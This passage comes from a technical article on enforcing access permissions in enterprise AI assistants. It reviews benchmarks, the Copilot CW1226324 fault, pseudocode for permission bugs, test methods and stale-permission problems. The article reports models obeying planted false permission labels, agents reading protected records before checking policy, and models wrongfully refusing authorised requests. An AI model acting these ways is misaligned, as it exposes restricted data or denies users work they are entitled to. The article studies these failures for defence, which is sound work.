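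Without context, the two halves of each pair are identical to the model, so it can pass only by giving different answers to the same input. The 5.8% therefore doesn't measure the models' judgement. The more useful figure in that row is 55.2%, the share of pairs in which the model carried out both the authorised and the unauthorised request.

For the last row, Siu and colleagues calculated the effect of an oracle, a hypothetical check that always knows which calls are unauthorised and blocks them. Blocking fixes the pairs in which the model carried out both requests:

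49.3% + 13.6% = 62.9%

A check does nothing for the 36.2% of cases in which the model carried out neither, because it can only stop calls, not make ones that the model missed.

The same sum for the first row gives 5.8% + 55.2% = 61.0%. So once code blocks the unauthorised calls, telling the model about permissions adds only about two percentage points on average. It helps some models much more: Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.9% of authorised requests without this context and 60.0% with it. The context helped mostly by preventing unauthorised actions, which code can do better when it has the necessary information. Code may lack that information for requests inside documents, because a permission list doesn't record which document caused a call. The oracle is therefore an upper bound for the 45 pairs that vary the author.

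With full context, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98–100% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33–61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 had the opposite problem, completing 79% of authorised requests but refusing only 32% of unauthorised ones. In an audit of 500 failures on authorised requests, 22% were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the material, such as "this is HR data," without mentioning the user's permissions. In another 12%, the model cited a missing permission that the system had not reported. With full context, 15% of failures were runs that reached the five-turn limit, not refusals, and excluding them raises the completion rate from 62.9% to 66.7%.

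Source labels and capability lists are also just text in the prompt, so someone can imitate them. When the testers planted a false label or permission in a document, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs.

The benchmark tests actions, such as sending an email, rather than which facts appear in an answer. Each action goes through a tool call, which code can inspect and block. A retrieval system's answers have no equivalent checkpoint, because a filter on their wording misses paraphrases. The oracle's perfect blocking therefore resembles an access check before text reaches the model more than a filter on the model's output.

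### Reading before checking

The models in SudoBench are from spring 2026, and the large American labs have released stronger ones since. Zhao and Lin's benchmark, also from November 2026, includes GPT 6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also uses pairs, but the agent has to search the company's records to find out whether a request is authorised. Some of those records are off limits until the agent has checked a condition, so the search itself can be a violation.

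For example, an agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows it to open the recipient's confidential bank record only after verification. To save time, the agent fetches the policy and the bank record together, discovers that verification failed, and correctly refuses to pay. But it has already read a record it was not allowed to read, the same kind of violation as putting a forbidden chunk in a model's input. A test that checked only the payment would miss this.

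On 100 difficult tasks, the best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of pairs. Of the 1,115 violations in unauthorised cases, 78.3% were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. The top two configurations scored nearly the same but failed in opposite ways. Gemini 4 Neon never took a prohibited action but read protected records too early in 34.3% of unauthorised cases. GPT 6.2 Astra seldom read records too early but refused or delayed 31.8% of legitimate requests.

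Zhao and Lin then wrote a separate set of tasks and froze it before running any model. On the 12 tasks with protected records, they added a checklist of about sixty words. It listed the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but didn't indicate whether those conditions held. Across four models and 144 runs in unauthorised cases, premature reads fell from 54 to one. Success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, rose to between 97.2% and 100%.

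This is impressive, but the suite was small. Each model attempted each task three times, for 36 pairs in all, and even a perfect score on 36 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. Over the full set of 24 tasks, only one of the four models' gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The checklist was also specific to each task, so whoever wrote it already had to know which rules applied. Zhao and Lin didn't test a general instruction to check permissions first, which is what most designers would write.

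Instructions nearly solved the problem in one benchmark but left more than a third of authorised requests undone in the other, largely because the two measure different failures. The checklist stopped agents from reading too early, but there were few wrongful refusals for it to fix, because the agents in that suite already completed 94–100% of the authorised work. On Zhao and Lin's harder tasks, wrongful refusals were common, and GPT 6.2 Astra's 31.8% is close to the 37% of authorised requests that SudoBench's models failed with full context.

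The two benchmarks' results still partly disagree. Zhao and Lin also gave the models the full policy and the deciding records, which resembles SudoBench's full context, and the models passed at least 97.2% of the pairs with protected records. The newer models may be better at using such information, or the tasks may have been easier. No model appears in both benchmarks, so the published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Running SudoBench's pairs on GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4 would be an inexpensive way to find out.

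### Which decisions need code

The strongest argument for having the model enforce access is that code can enforce only what somebody has recorded. A list of groups can't be used to share one fact in a sentence while withholding another, or to distinguish a nurse who is treating a patient from one who is just curious. A company that waits for perfect labels may never deploy an assistant, or may deploy one that withholds so much that people stop using it. Models also judge fairly well once they have the facts. In Zhao and Lin's harder tasks, the four strongest configurations avoided violations in 97–100% of unauthorised cases when they had gathered enough evidence before acting.

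The best argument for enforcing access in code is that a tester can check a deterministic rule against every combination of role and label. A model's decision can depend on the wording of the question and on everything else in the prompt, so passing a test shows only that the model handled the cases tested. Leak rates of several percent are normal in the experiments above, and each leak looks like an ordinary helpful answer. Siu and colleagues tested the strongest models, as did Zhao and Lin, and both groups conclude that systems still need enforcement outside the model.

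For anything that would be costly to leak, the case for code is much stronger. A model can still contribute safely if it can only remove material from what the code allows. Let M be the set of chunks that a filter model approves. If the system sends the answering model only chunks that pass both checks, then

C = M ∩ (P \ X) ⊆ P \ X

whatever M contains. If P and X are right, a bad judgement by the filter model can withhold permitted text, but it can't let a forbidden chunk through.

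Code should therefore establish the user's identity and enforce read permissions, processing exclusions and permission for each tool call. A model can decide how much detail to give from permitted text, or refuse when a question doesn't fit the user's stated purpose. It can also suggest labels during ingestion, as long as a person approves any label that would widen access. When a paragraph mixes sensitivity levels, the safe default is to withhold the whole chunk and let someone write a version for wider use. A company might reasonably leave that choice to a role-trained model if a leak would only be embarrassing, as with a draft product roadmap, but not for the acquisition file.

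A cautious model that can veto material the user is permitted to see may refuse whatever looks sensitive. The designer should test the veto on users who are entitled to sensitive files, such as the deal team, because wrongful refusals will harm them most.

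## Code errors in the permission check

Access rules in code are easier to test than a model's judgement, but the code can still contain bugs. In early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails that companies had told it not to use. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

### The Copilot fault CW1226324

Administrators can use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from processing content with sensitivity labels such as Confidential. Because of a code error, Copilot Chat failed to apply the policy in two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts. A user who asked about a deal could get a summary of a Confidential email they had written about it. The policy seems to have worked normally in other folders, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

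Microsoft alerted customers on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site that saw a log of the alerts, reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the fault. A week later, Microsoft dated the fault to 21 January, 13 days before the first alert. Microsoft was still monitoring the patch's rollout to the remaining systems on 19 February, and TechInformed reports that it had reached most of the affected systems by the next day.

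The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and didn't mention that it was bypassing a policy. The Stack suggests that this bland wording is why the alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it. Even Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a publication for people who administer these products, learned from a reader's comment that the fault had affected its own systems. Most users had little reason to complain, since Copilot had given them helpful answers about their own email.

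Microsoft later said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because the emails were the user's own and Microsoft documents that Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who sends it. So the simple property, C ⊆ P, may have held throughout.

But the companies had also set a processing exclusion, which requires C ⊆ P \ X, and that exclusion failed. Suppose a law firm promises a client that no AI system will process its correspondence. Copilot breaks that promise when it summarises a lawyer's email to the client, even if only the lawyer sees the summary. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". The policies weren't working in two folders, so this can only mean that nobody had changed them. Microsoft conceded in the same statement that Copilot should have excluded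 the protected content.

This is less serious than showing the emails to a colleague, although a user could paste the summary into an unlabelled document and share it. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, but Microsoft replied only with its general statement.

The cause is unclear. The alert attributed the problem to a "code issue", but according to the later statement, also quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft had deployed a "configuration update". Both could be accurate. Large cloud services often ship a code fix turned off and then enable it through a setting. Alternatively, the code might have read its list of folders from a settings file that omitted two of them. The spokesperson may also have used "configuration update" loosely.

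The published accounts also don't establish when the fault began. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros treats 21 January as the date of the first customer report, while The Stack says it could be the date of an update that broke the policy. If it is the date of the first report, the fault could be much older. This matters for testing because a test before the first deployment would catch a fault that had always been there, but catching one introduced later would take a test after each release. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report to settle the question. It also pointed out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder should have been easy to think of.

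### Leaks between customers

Other code errors have broken the simple property. On 1 May 2025 the project-management company Asana released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI assistants to other software. UpGuard (2025) reports that the server had a bug, apparently from its first day, that could show one organisation's data to users at another. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code, then notified customers on 16 June. The exposed material could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

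Asana had no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or looked at another customer's data. It still asked organisations to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. It offered them logs, but customers had to work out which of their assistants' answers had used someone else's files.

A customer of the accounting software company Sage found a similar fault. According to Futurism, the customer asked Sage Copilot, then in early access, for a list of recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. It called the fault a "minor issue" that had shown "unrelated business information" to very few customers. It denied leaking sensitive data, but the customer had no right to see data from other accounts, whether or not it was sensitive.

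Neither account explains the coding error. Several of the bugs below would produce the same symptoms, so the incidents are better evidence that such leaks happen than evidence of which bug is most common.

### Five recurring bugs

The first bug is a path that skips the check. It often appears when someone adds a feature to a system that already works. Here, a developer has extended the assistant so that it also reads files linked from the chunks it finds:

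```
chunks = remove_forbidden(search(question), user)
for link in links_in(chunks):
    chunks = chunks + fetch(link)      # added later, no check
send_to_model(question, chunks)
```

The original search is still safe, so the old tests pass. CW1226324 looks like this bug from the outside, because most folders were checked and two were not, but an incomplete setting would look the same. The simplest repair is to move the check to just before `send_to_model`, where every route has to pass through it.

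If the system writes a log entry only inside `remove_forbidden`, a chunk that skips the function does not appear in the logs. The system should therefore separately log the ID of every chunk in the final prompt. Any chunk in this second log without a matching access decision has skipped the check.

A developer can also introduce a leak while trying to keep the assistant running during an outage:

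```
try:
    allowed = authorise(user, chunk_ids)
except Timeout:
    allowed = chunk_ids                # fails open
```

On 30 March 2026, some file inspections in one US region of Cisco Secure Access, a service that inspects companies' network traffic, timed out for about 37 minutes, and the service let through certain files that it should have blocked. Pingoru's *Cisco Secure Access incident* (2026) reproduces the company's notice. A permission check in a retrieval system can fail in the same way if it times out.

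A fail-open error appears in the logs as a timeout followed by a normal answer. If the code discards the error without recording it, response times may still reveal it, because many requests will last almost exactly as long as the timeout. The number of chunks per answer may also rise, since nothing is removing forbidden ones. A tester can check for the bug by switching off the authorisation service in a test environment. The assistant should then return an error or use only public documents.

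An empty filter can be just as dangerous:

```
groups = directory.groups_of(user)     # empty for a new contractor
if groups is not empty:
    filter = "readers include any of " + groups
else:
    filter = none                      # search treats this as "no restriction"
results = search(question, filter)
```

A contractor who belongs to no groups should see almost nothing, but if the code treats an empty group list as no filter, the search covers the whole collection. Developers easily miss this error because their own accounts usually belong to several groups. Early previews of Azure AI Search had a related flaw and returned every document to an application that sent no user token. An empty group list should match no documents, and the search function should reject any call without a filter.

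This bug is easy to find if the log includes the filter as the search engine received it. The filter field will be blank, and the results will come from many documents whose access lists are unrelated. Testing with an account that belongs to no groups would also expose the bug right away.

The fourth mistake can be a single wrong argument:

```
results = search(question, identity = app.service_account)
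# should be: identity = user.token
```

Searching the index with a service account instead of the user's token creates the confused-deputy problem, even though the search engine works correctly. A developer may use the service account to get a prototype running and forget to replace it, or may write a background job that has no user token to pass on. The search log then shows the same identity for every question, while the application's log shows hundreds of different people. Another sign is that the permission check's refusal rate drops to zero after a release. This is worth investigating at a company with many restricted files, where some refusals are normal.

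Finally, a cache can give one person's answer to another:

```
key = hash(question)
if key in cache:
    return cache[key]                  # may be someone else's answer
answer = answer_with_access_gate(user, question)
cache[key] = answer
return answer
```

At the invented company, the chief financial officer asks, "Are we buying another company this year?" and gets a correct answer from the acquisition file. An hour later the sales employee types the same words and gets the same answer from the cache, without any search or permission check. Adding the user's ID to the cache key prevents this but makes the cache less useful. A key based on the user's full set of permissions would let people with identical access share answers, but it has to include everything the access decision used. Even then, an answer can stay in the cache after the permission that allowed it is revoked, so the gate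 should recheck the user's access to the sources before reusing an answer.

In the logs, the sales employee's question has an answer but no matching search, and the answer's ID also appears under another user's name. Testers will see the leak only if the permitted user asks first and the forbidden user then repeats the question exactly. If the forbidden user asks first, the cache stores a harmless "I found nothing," and the permitted user gets that answer too.

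### A leak below the access gate

A shared cache inside the model server can leak text even when the gate decides every request correctly. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, describes such a case on its own servers in *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026). As a model reads a prompt, the server stores intermediate results in memory called the KV cache, which the model uses while it writes the answer. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains that Cloudflare's servers overwrote this memory between requests without clearing it first, which is common practice because it is faster.

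Cloudflare let customers send prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens to GLM-5.3, but the cache on the machines that read the prompts could hold only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this before launch but assumed that SGLang, the open-source software running the model, would reject a prompt that didn't fit. Instead, a bug in SGLang exposed parts of the cache left over from other requests. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers contained text from other customers' requests, all in response to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

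*Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) notes that the leak produced no error message. An outside researcher reported it on 8 September. Cloudflare's own tests had checked status codes, which show whether a request succeeded, but a response containing someone else's text can still have a success code.

In a retrieval system, the stranger's text could include retrieved chunks. The gate might correctly give the acquisition file to the deal team, but a passage from it could then appear in another user's answer, and the gate's logs would show no error. Testing for this requires putting a distinctive phrase in one user's prompt and searching for it in other users' answers, including answers to prompts close to the maximum length.

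### Planting marked documents

The most direct way to find these bugs is to plant recognisable documents and try to retrieve them. First, the tester lists every route by which text can reach the model, including every source, every folder or mailbox within it, and every way of getting there, such as search, an open file, an attachment, a followed link or a cached answer. The list should include drafts, archives, shared mailboxes and deleted items. It should also cover each application people use, because two applications may fetch the same file through different code. Microsoft specifically mentioned folders in Outlook desktop in its statement on CW1226324.

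Microsoft's documentation shows why the list has to be this detailed. Copilot's label exclusion covers emails sent on or after 1 January 2025 but not older ones, and it doesn't cover calendar invitations. The DLP check also doesn't scan files uploaded to a prompt. Microsoft documents these limits, so they aren't bugs, but an administrator who tested only a recent email would miss them. The limits also change. *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, from itelio, reproduces a notice extending the exclusion in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to files in all storage locations, including a user's own computer. Previously, the exclusion could depend on where a file was stored.

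The tester then plants three documents on each route. The first is open to everyone, the second is restricted to a few readers, and the third is restricted to the same readers and also carries an excluded label. Each contains an invented fact, such as "The Heron Lantern project has a budget of €48,213." The tester should use a different project and number in each document, so that a leaked number identifies the document and the route. A model can repeat a project's name from the question without having read the document, so the question should ask for the number without including it.

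The table shows which documents should reach the model.

| Planted document | User on the restricted list | User not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everybody | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted | Yes | No |
| Restricted, with an excluded label | No | No |

A fault like CW1226324 would change only the bottom-left cell. A tester who queried only as forbidden users would miss it, because those users still couldn't retrieve the email. The open document shows whether the search works on that route. If the assistant can't find it, failing to find the other two doesn't show that the permission check blocked them. The restricted document also shows whether the check wrongly blocks permitted users.

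*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) uses a related method for Copilot. The tester records an answer before creating the policy, asks the same question after the policy takes effect, and compares the two answers to show that the policy caused the change. Microsoft says that a policy update can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) found that some new policies took days. A tester who checks a policy on the first afternoon may therefore mistake a delay for a bug. The reverse mistake is possible after an administrator removes a policy, since the old block may still be in force.

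Where possible, the tester should examine the prompt as well as the answer, since the prompt may contain a forbidden chunk that the model doesn't mention. With a bought product such as Copilot, the customer usually can't see the full prompt and has to rely on answers, citations and audit records.

Those records have had problems too. When Microsoft first previewed the exclusion, it produced neither alerts nor audit records, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) found it very hard to tell when the policy had blocked something. Microsoft has since added alerts. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* describes an earlier Copilot glitch that allowed false audit logs. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked. According to a Microsoft notice, since July 2026 Copilot has shown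 a standard message when a policy restricts content, so testers can more easily tell a block from a failed search.

The tester also has to decide whether a title counts as a leak. After the fix for CW1226324, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a Confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The exclusion worked as designed, since Microsoft allows excluded items to appear in citations. Showing the title is harmless for most files, but a title like "Offer for Northgate Ltd" reveals the acquisition.

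### How many queries a test needs

Some teams test with a random sample of ordinary questions instead. If each question independently has a probability r of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in n questions is

P(no leaks) = (1 − r)ⁿ

Take r = 0.2%, the rate in the simulated-bug experiment on database filters. A thousand questions should produce two leaks on average. But the chance of seeing none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, so roughly one test in seven would pass a system that leaks. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one leak, the tester needs

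n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,500

questions. The same formula gives the meaning of a clean result. If 1,000 questions produce no leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is the value of r at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

The limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of clean questions. At the invented company, which gets 10,000 questions a day, a limit of 0.3% would allow 30 leaks a day, so a clean test of this size is not very reassuring. Lowering the limit to one leak a day would take about 30,000 clean questions, or three days of the company's traffic.

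These figures also assume that the tester notices every leak. If the tester reads only the answers, and the model mentions a forbidden chunk only half the times it receives one, the test needs about twice as many questions for the same chance of catching the bug.

The larger problem is that bugs often affect only one folder. The overall leak rate is then

r = w × f

where w is the share of questions that reach the faulty folder and f is the share of those that leak. Suppose the permission check skips the acquisition folder completely, so f is 100%, but only one question in 10,000 retrieves anything from it. The overall rate is 0.01%, and 1,000 random questions would come back clean about 90% of the time. Even the 1,500-question test would pass the system 86% of the time. Most of the sample would be about holidays and expenses, and it would test the same working code over and over.

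A planted document raises w to nearly 100% for its folder, because the tester writes a question that only this document can answer. If the bug is consistent, one query as the right user will find it. An intermittent bug takes more queries. For example, one server in five might still run the old code while a provider rolls out a patch. If each query goes to a random server, 14 queries have a 95% chance of reaching a faulty one, since the chance that all of them miss is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. A system with 40 routes would need 560 queries for each combination of document and user. A program can run the 560 queries after every release, and they are far fewer than the 30,000 random questions needed to find the bug in the acquisition folder.

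Planted documents, however, can test only the routes on the tester's list, and a forgotten route is likely to be missing a check. A company that controls its own system can cover this gap by checking real traffic. A second program compares the IDs of all the chunks that entered prompts that day with the access lists and exclusions in force when each question arrived. For 80,000 chunks a day this is a small job, so the company doesn't need to sample. The company should write this program separately from the gate, because a copy of the gate's code would repeat its mistakes. The program should also read permissions from the original source, not from the copy in the index.

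## Configuration drift and out-of-date permissions

An access check with no bugs can still enforce the wrong policy, because most checks rely on a copy of the permissions that can become outdated. If a lawyer leaves a deal team and the company removes her access to the acquisition file in SharePoint, the check still lets her retrieve the file through the index until the index's copy of the permissions is updated. Tests with planted documents don't catch this problem because nobody changes the permissions on those documents.

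### Where a SharePoint pipeline goes out of date

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system built for a customer with highly sensitive files. An ingestion program reads each file and its permissions through Microsoft Graph, the Microsoft 365 API. SharePoint permissions pass down from site to library to folder to file, so the program works out one effective list of readers for each file. It stores this list with the file's text in the index, identifying people and groups by ID because names and email addresses can change. The application then pre-filters each search by the user's ID and groups.

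The table shows where drift can enter.

| Step | What changes later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator gives the program access to chosen sites | A team moves to a new site | The assistant can't find the team's new files |
| The program reads a file's permissions | The owner removes a reader | The reader keeps access until the next run |
| It works out what the file inherits | Someone changes the folder's permissions | Every file in the folder may keep the old list |
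| It stores the file's groups | Someone leaves a group | No harm if the application looks up memberships for each question, but a stale grant if the program stored the members' names |
| It copies the list onto each chunk | An update fails halfway | Some chunks of a file have the new list and others the old one |

Azure AI Search also has its own indexer for SharePoint, which can miss permission changes. Before a preview version released in May 2026, it captured a file's permissions only when it first read the file. It now picks up permission changes on every successful run for files that have their own permissions. But Microsoft warns that it doesn't automatically pick up changes to permissions that files inherit from a site, library or folder, so an administrator has to request a permissions resync. If a company removes outside advisers from a project folder, the index will still list them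 as allowed to read the files that inherit its permissions until that resync, even if the indexer runs successfully every hour.

Nested groups cause a similar problem. Suppose the file is open to the group "Deal team", which contains the group "Outside counsel". If the ingestion program replaces both groups with their members' names, removing a lawyer from "Outside counsel" makes the stored list out of date but doesn't change the file, so a sync that looks for changed files will miss it. If the program stores only "Deal team" and the application looks up only direct memberships, the outside lawyers can't find the file. Microsoft's design guide warns that unexpanded groups cause "silent overexposure", but if the filter only grants access, it seems more likely to block people who should have access.

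The guide's sample code also stores a file's groups as one comma-separated string, then filters them as if they were a list. A developer who copies the code will probably get an error. If the index instead stores the string as a list with one item, a file shared with two groups will match neither group.

### How many stale grants are outstanding

Suppose people at the invented company lose access to a file 40 times a day. With a sync every night, a revocation waits half a day on average, so the average number of stale grants is

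40 per day × 0.5 days = 20

With a sync every five minutes, the average wait is 2.5 minutes, and the number falls to

40 × (2.5 / 1,440) ≈ 0.07

This calculation assumes that revocations arrive evenly and every sync succeeds. If one nightly sync fails, the number of revocations not yet applied to the index climbs from 40 to 80 over the next day, an average of 60. The calculation also leaves out changes that the sync never detects, such as those to inherited permissions. These changes accumulate no matter how often the sync runs.

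A stale grant becomes a leak only if the person asks something that retrieves the file. Each employee asks about five questions a day. If one in 1,000 of an affected person's questions matches the file, 20 stale grants produce one leak every ten days. With the five-minute sync, there would be about one every eight years. One in 1,000 is a guess, and probably too low for someone who has just left a project and still has questions about it.

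If an index holds out-of-date permissions, a lawyer who has left a deal team may still be able to retrieve the team's files. She has often read them already, which limits the harm. But if the system syncs text every hour and permissions every night, she could also retrieve paragraphs that the team wrote after she left.

Software agents can make more unauthorised calls on an out-of-date permission because they search much faster than people. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the number of these calls by multiplying an agent's speed by the time its old permission lasts. In a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step, a permission that expired after 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls. Rechecking the permission on use, with some delay, allowed 2,400. Sending out each revocation immediately allowed 500, because the message took five steps to arrive. Limiting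 each permission to 50 uses allowed 50. The arithmetic is right, but the simulation adds little evidence because its results follow directly from the formulas. A use limit works badly for people, since 50 uses last ten days at five questions a day, so a cached permission should also have a time limit.

### Periodic sync, events and live checks

The invented company has about 5,000 files if each one yields a hundred chunks. The table compares four ways to keep their permissions current.

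| Design | Permission requests per day | Average stale grants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sync every night | 5,000 | 20 | Long delays |
| Full sync every five minutes | 1.44 million | 0.07 | Cost, and limits on requests to the source |
| Updates triggered by events, plus a full nightly sync | 5,000, plus one per change | 0.2 if 1% of events go missing | Lost events |
| Live check of every retrieved chunk | 80,000 | Close to 0 | Slower answers, and none during an outage |

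A frequent sync takes much less work if the source can list what has changed since the last run. A sync can also refresh permissions without rereading the files, an option Microsoft offers for its data lake storage.

In an event-driven design, SharePoint notifies the ingestion program of a change, and the program updates the affected chunks within seconds. A change to a large folder may require many thousands of chunk updates. Notifications can also get lost, and subscriptions expire unless someone renews them. If 1% of notifications were lost, 12 more stale grants would accumulate every month without the nightly sync to remove them.

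Checking permissions live takes fewer requests than a full sync every five minutes, but the user has to wait for the check. Microsoft's Azure AI Search looks up group memberships live but stores copies of each file's access list, so removing someone from a group takes effect sooner than removing them from a file's access list. To apply the full SharePoint permission model, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly instead of an indexed copy, although it meters that service separately.

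Even after an update reaches the index, the search engine may take a moment to apply it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured this delay in the vector database Milvus while studying how to hide malicious documents. Under the two looser consistency settings, a hidden item typically stayed retrievable for about 0.3 seconds. Under the two stricter ones, no completed search returned it. The delay is negligible compared with that of a nightly sync, but an automated test that revokes access and searches immediately could report a leak that has already ended.

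For most restricted files, events with a nightly sync are a reasonable compromise. The acquisition file justifies a live check.

### Deleted text that stays in the index

If someone deletes a file from SharePoint, its chunks can remain searchable under their old permissions, because a sync that retrieves only changed files may miss the deletion. Microsoft notes that its SharePoint indexer treats a renamed folder as new content, so after a move or rename, an administrator should also confirm that the chunks from the old path are gone.

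Deleting a chunk from the index may not erase it. Removing a vector would break the links that the search follows, so many databases only mark it as deleted and leave it out of results (soft deletion). In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems and deleted 500. ChromaDB returned nothing for the deleted passages, but all 500 vectors were still in its index file, practically unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. The evidence for Weaviate is weaker because they could not extract vectors from its file format and observed only that the database grew after the deletion.

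Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from vectors, recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted biographies of living people. Some of these could have been lucky guesses or appeared in other records, so another test used 50 deleted records whose details appeared nowhere in the remaining data. The model recovered at least one detail from nine of them. On invented patient records, it recovered half of the surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers.

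The attack did much worse on real intensive-care notes, scoring below 0.01 on a text-overlap scale from 0 to 1, against 0.207 for Wikipedia. Retraining on medical text and changing how the model generated its output raised the score to 0.232 on the records Liu and colleagues kept for that test. They caution that when an attack barely works on unprotected data, a low score after adding a defence is little evidence that the defence works.

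Chakraborttii and colleagues also claim that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, but their test doesn't establish this because they compared text they had already reconstructed using other models. When they attacked vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, the score was 0.020. The practical risk therefore depends heavily on the embedding model, though a copied vector could become readable later as reconstruction improves.

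The attacker needs the raw files, for example from a stolen backup or a badly configured storage account. The gate can work perfectly, and C ⊆ P still holds, but a company that promised to erase a client's data may have broken that promise.

Rebuilding the index can remove deleted vectors from the live system, but not from copies made earlier. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery to zero. But their design encrypts the vectors at deletion, so a backup from the day before still contains readable vectors and needs its own encryption and an expiry date.

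### Restoring a backup

A backup contains old permissions as well as old text. Suppose the index fails on Thursday night and the company restores Monday night's copy. This restores all access revoked in the past three days, or about 120 stale grants, along with every chunk deleted since Monday. The next sync may not correct these errors. An incremental sync requests changes from SharePoint since its last run, and if the system stores the time of that run outside the index, the sync will start from Thursday and miss the changes from those three days.

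Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each revocation, known as a tombstone, for as long as any copy of the revoked item exists. They also recommend applying these records during every restore or rebuild, including a rebuild to replace the embedding model. They didn't test a restore, so no measurements support this advice.

The operator has to store the tombstones separately from the index's backups, or the restore will roll them back too. Each one must record the document's ID, the user or group that lost access, and the time. After a restore, the operator should keep the index offline until they have applied the tombstones and any later grants in order and then run a full permission sync.

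A full comparison with SharePoint would correct most of the errors by itself. Tombstones matter most when SharePoint has also been restored from an old copy, because the index and SharePoint then contain the same withdrawn permissions and a comparison finds no difference.

### Missing labels and uncovered products

A processing exclusion can also drift. Bertram points out that a file can be labelled Highly Confidential while no Copilot rule refers to that label. Many sensitive files have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (December 2026) reported a planned control for Cowork, a Microsoft agent for multi-step tasks, that would exclude files and emails already classified as sensitive even if nobody had labelled them. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

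The set of products a policy covers also changes. Microsoft's exclusion policy covered only Copilot Chat when it appeared in March 2025. *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025), from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, describes a preview that extended it to the Office apps that May. Coverage of files on a user's own computer came later because Copilot had been looking up labels through SharePoint or OneDrive addresses, according to the notice that itelio reproduces. Cowork then needed its own extension, which *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), on the blog Information security and compliance, lists among the updates for November 2026.

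GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, has had the same delay. Its coding assistant lets companies exclude files, but this feature became generally available in the standalone app and the command-line version only in September 2026, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). GitHub had also listed the Edit and Agent modes in code editors as not supporting exclusions. An administrator who excluded a file in 2025 could reasonably have thought the assistant would never read it.

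For some products, no setting will help. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* calls the lack of exclusion support in Security Copilot agents "a coverage boundary, not a configuration gap", and advises companies to rely on detection and accept the remaining risk. Where possible, it is safer not to give such an agent access to restricted files. Microsoft was more cautious with Azure AI Search, where it doesn't support autocomplete on indexes that enforce sensitivity labels, because autocomplete can't yet apply them.

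New connectors need the same caution, since one that imports a company wiki may bring in the text without its permissions. A company's list of routes to test should include every such product and connector, with the date someone last tested whether each one excludes restricted content. New products and connectors should start without access to that content.

### Permissions that are too broad at the source

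An access filter that is perfectly synchronised with the source permissions can still reveal too much if those permissions are too broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch from December 2026 in which an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals and it tells her, based on a restructuring file, that her job ends in February.

The employee is fictional, but Michael Bargury, Zenity's technology chief, told John that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. Zenity sells software that monitors agents, and Bargury gave no figures, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The explanation is still convincing: companies share sites with all staff, create public links, and leave group memberships unreviewed for years.

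Many of these problems existed before companies had assistants. Bargury argues that permission systems relied on files being hard to find. A curious employee could find the restructuring file, but might have to search for hours. An assistant removes that protection, because the file can be the top result for an innocent question about next year's goals.

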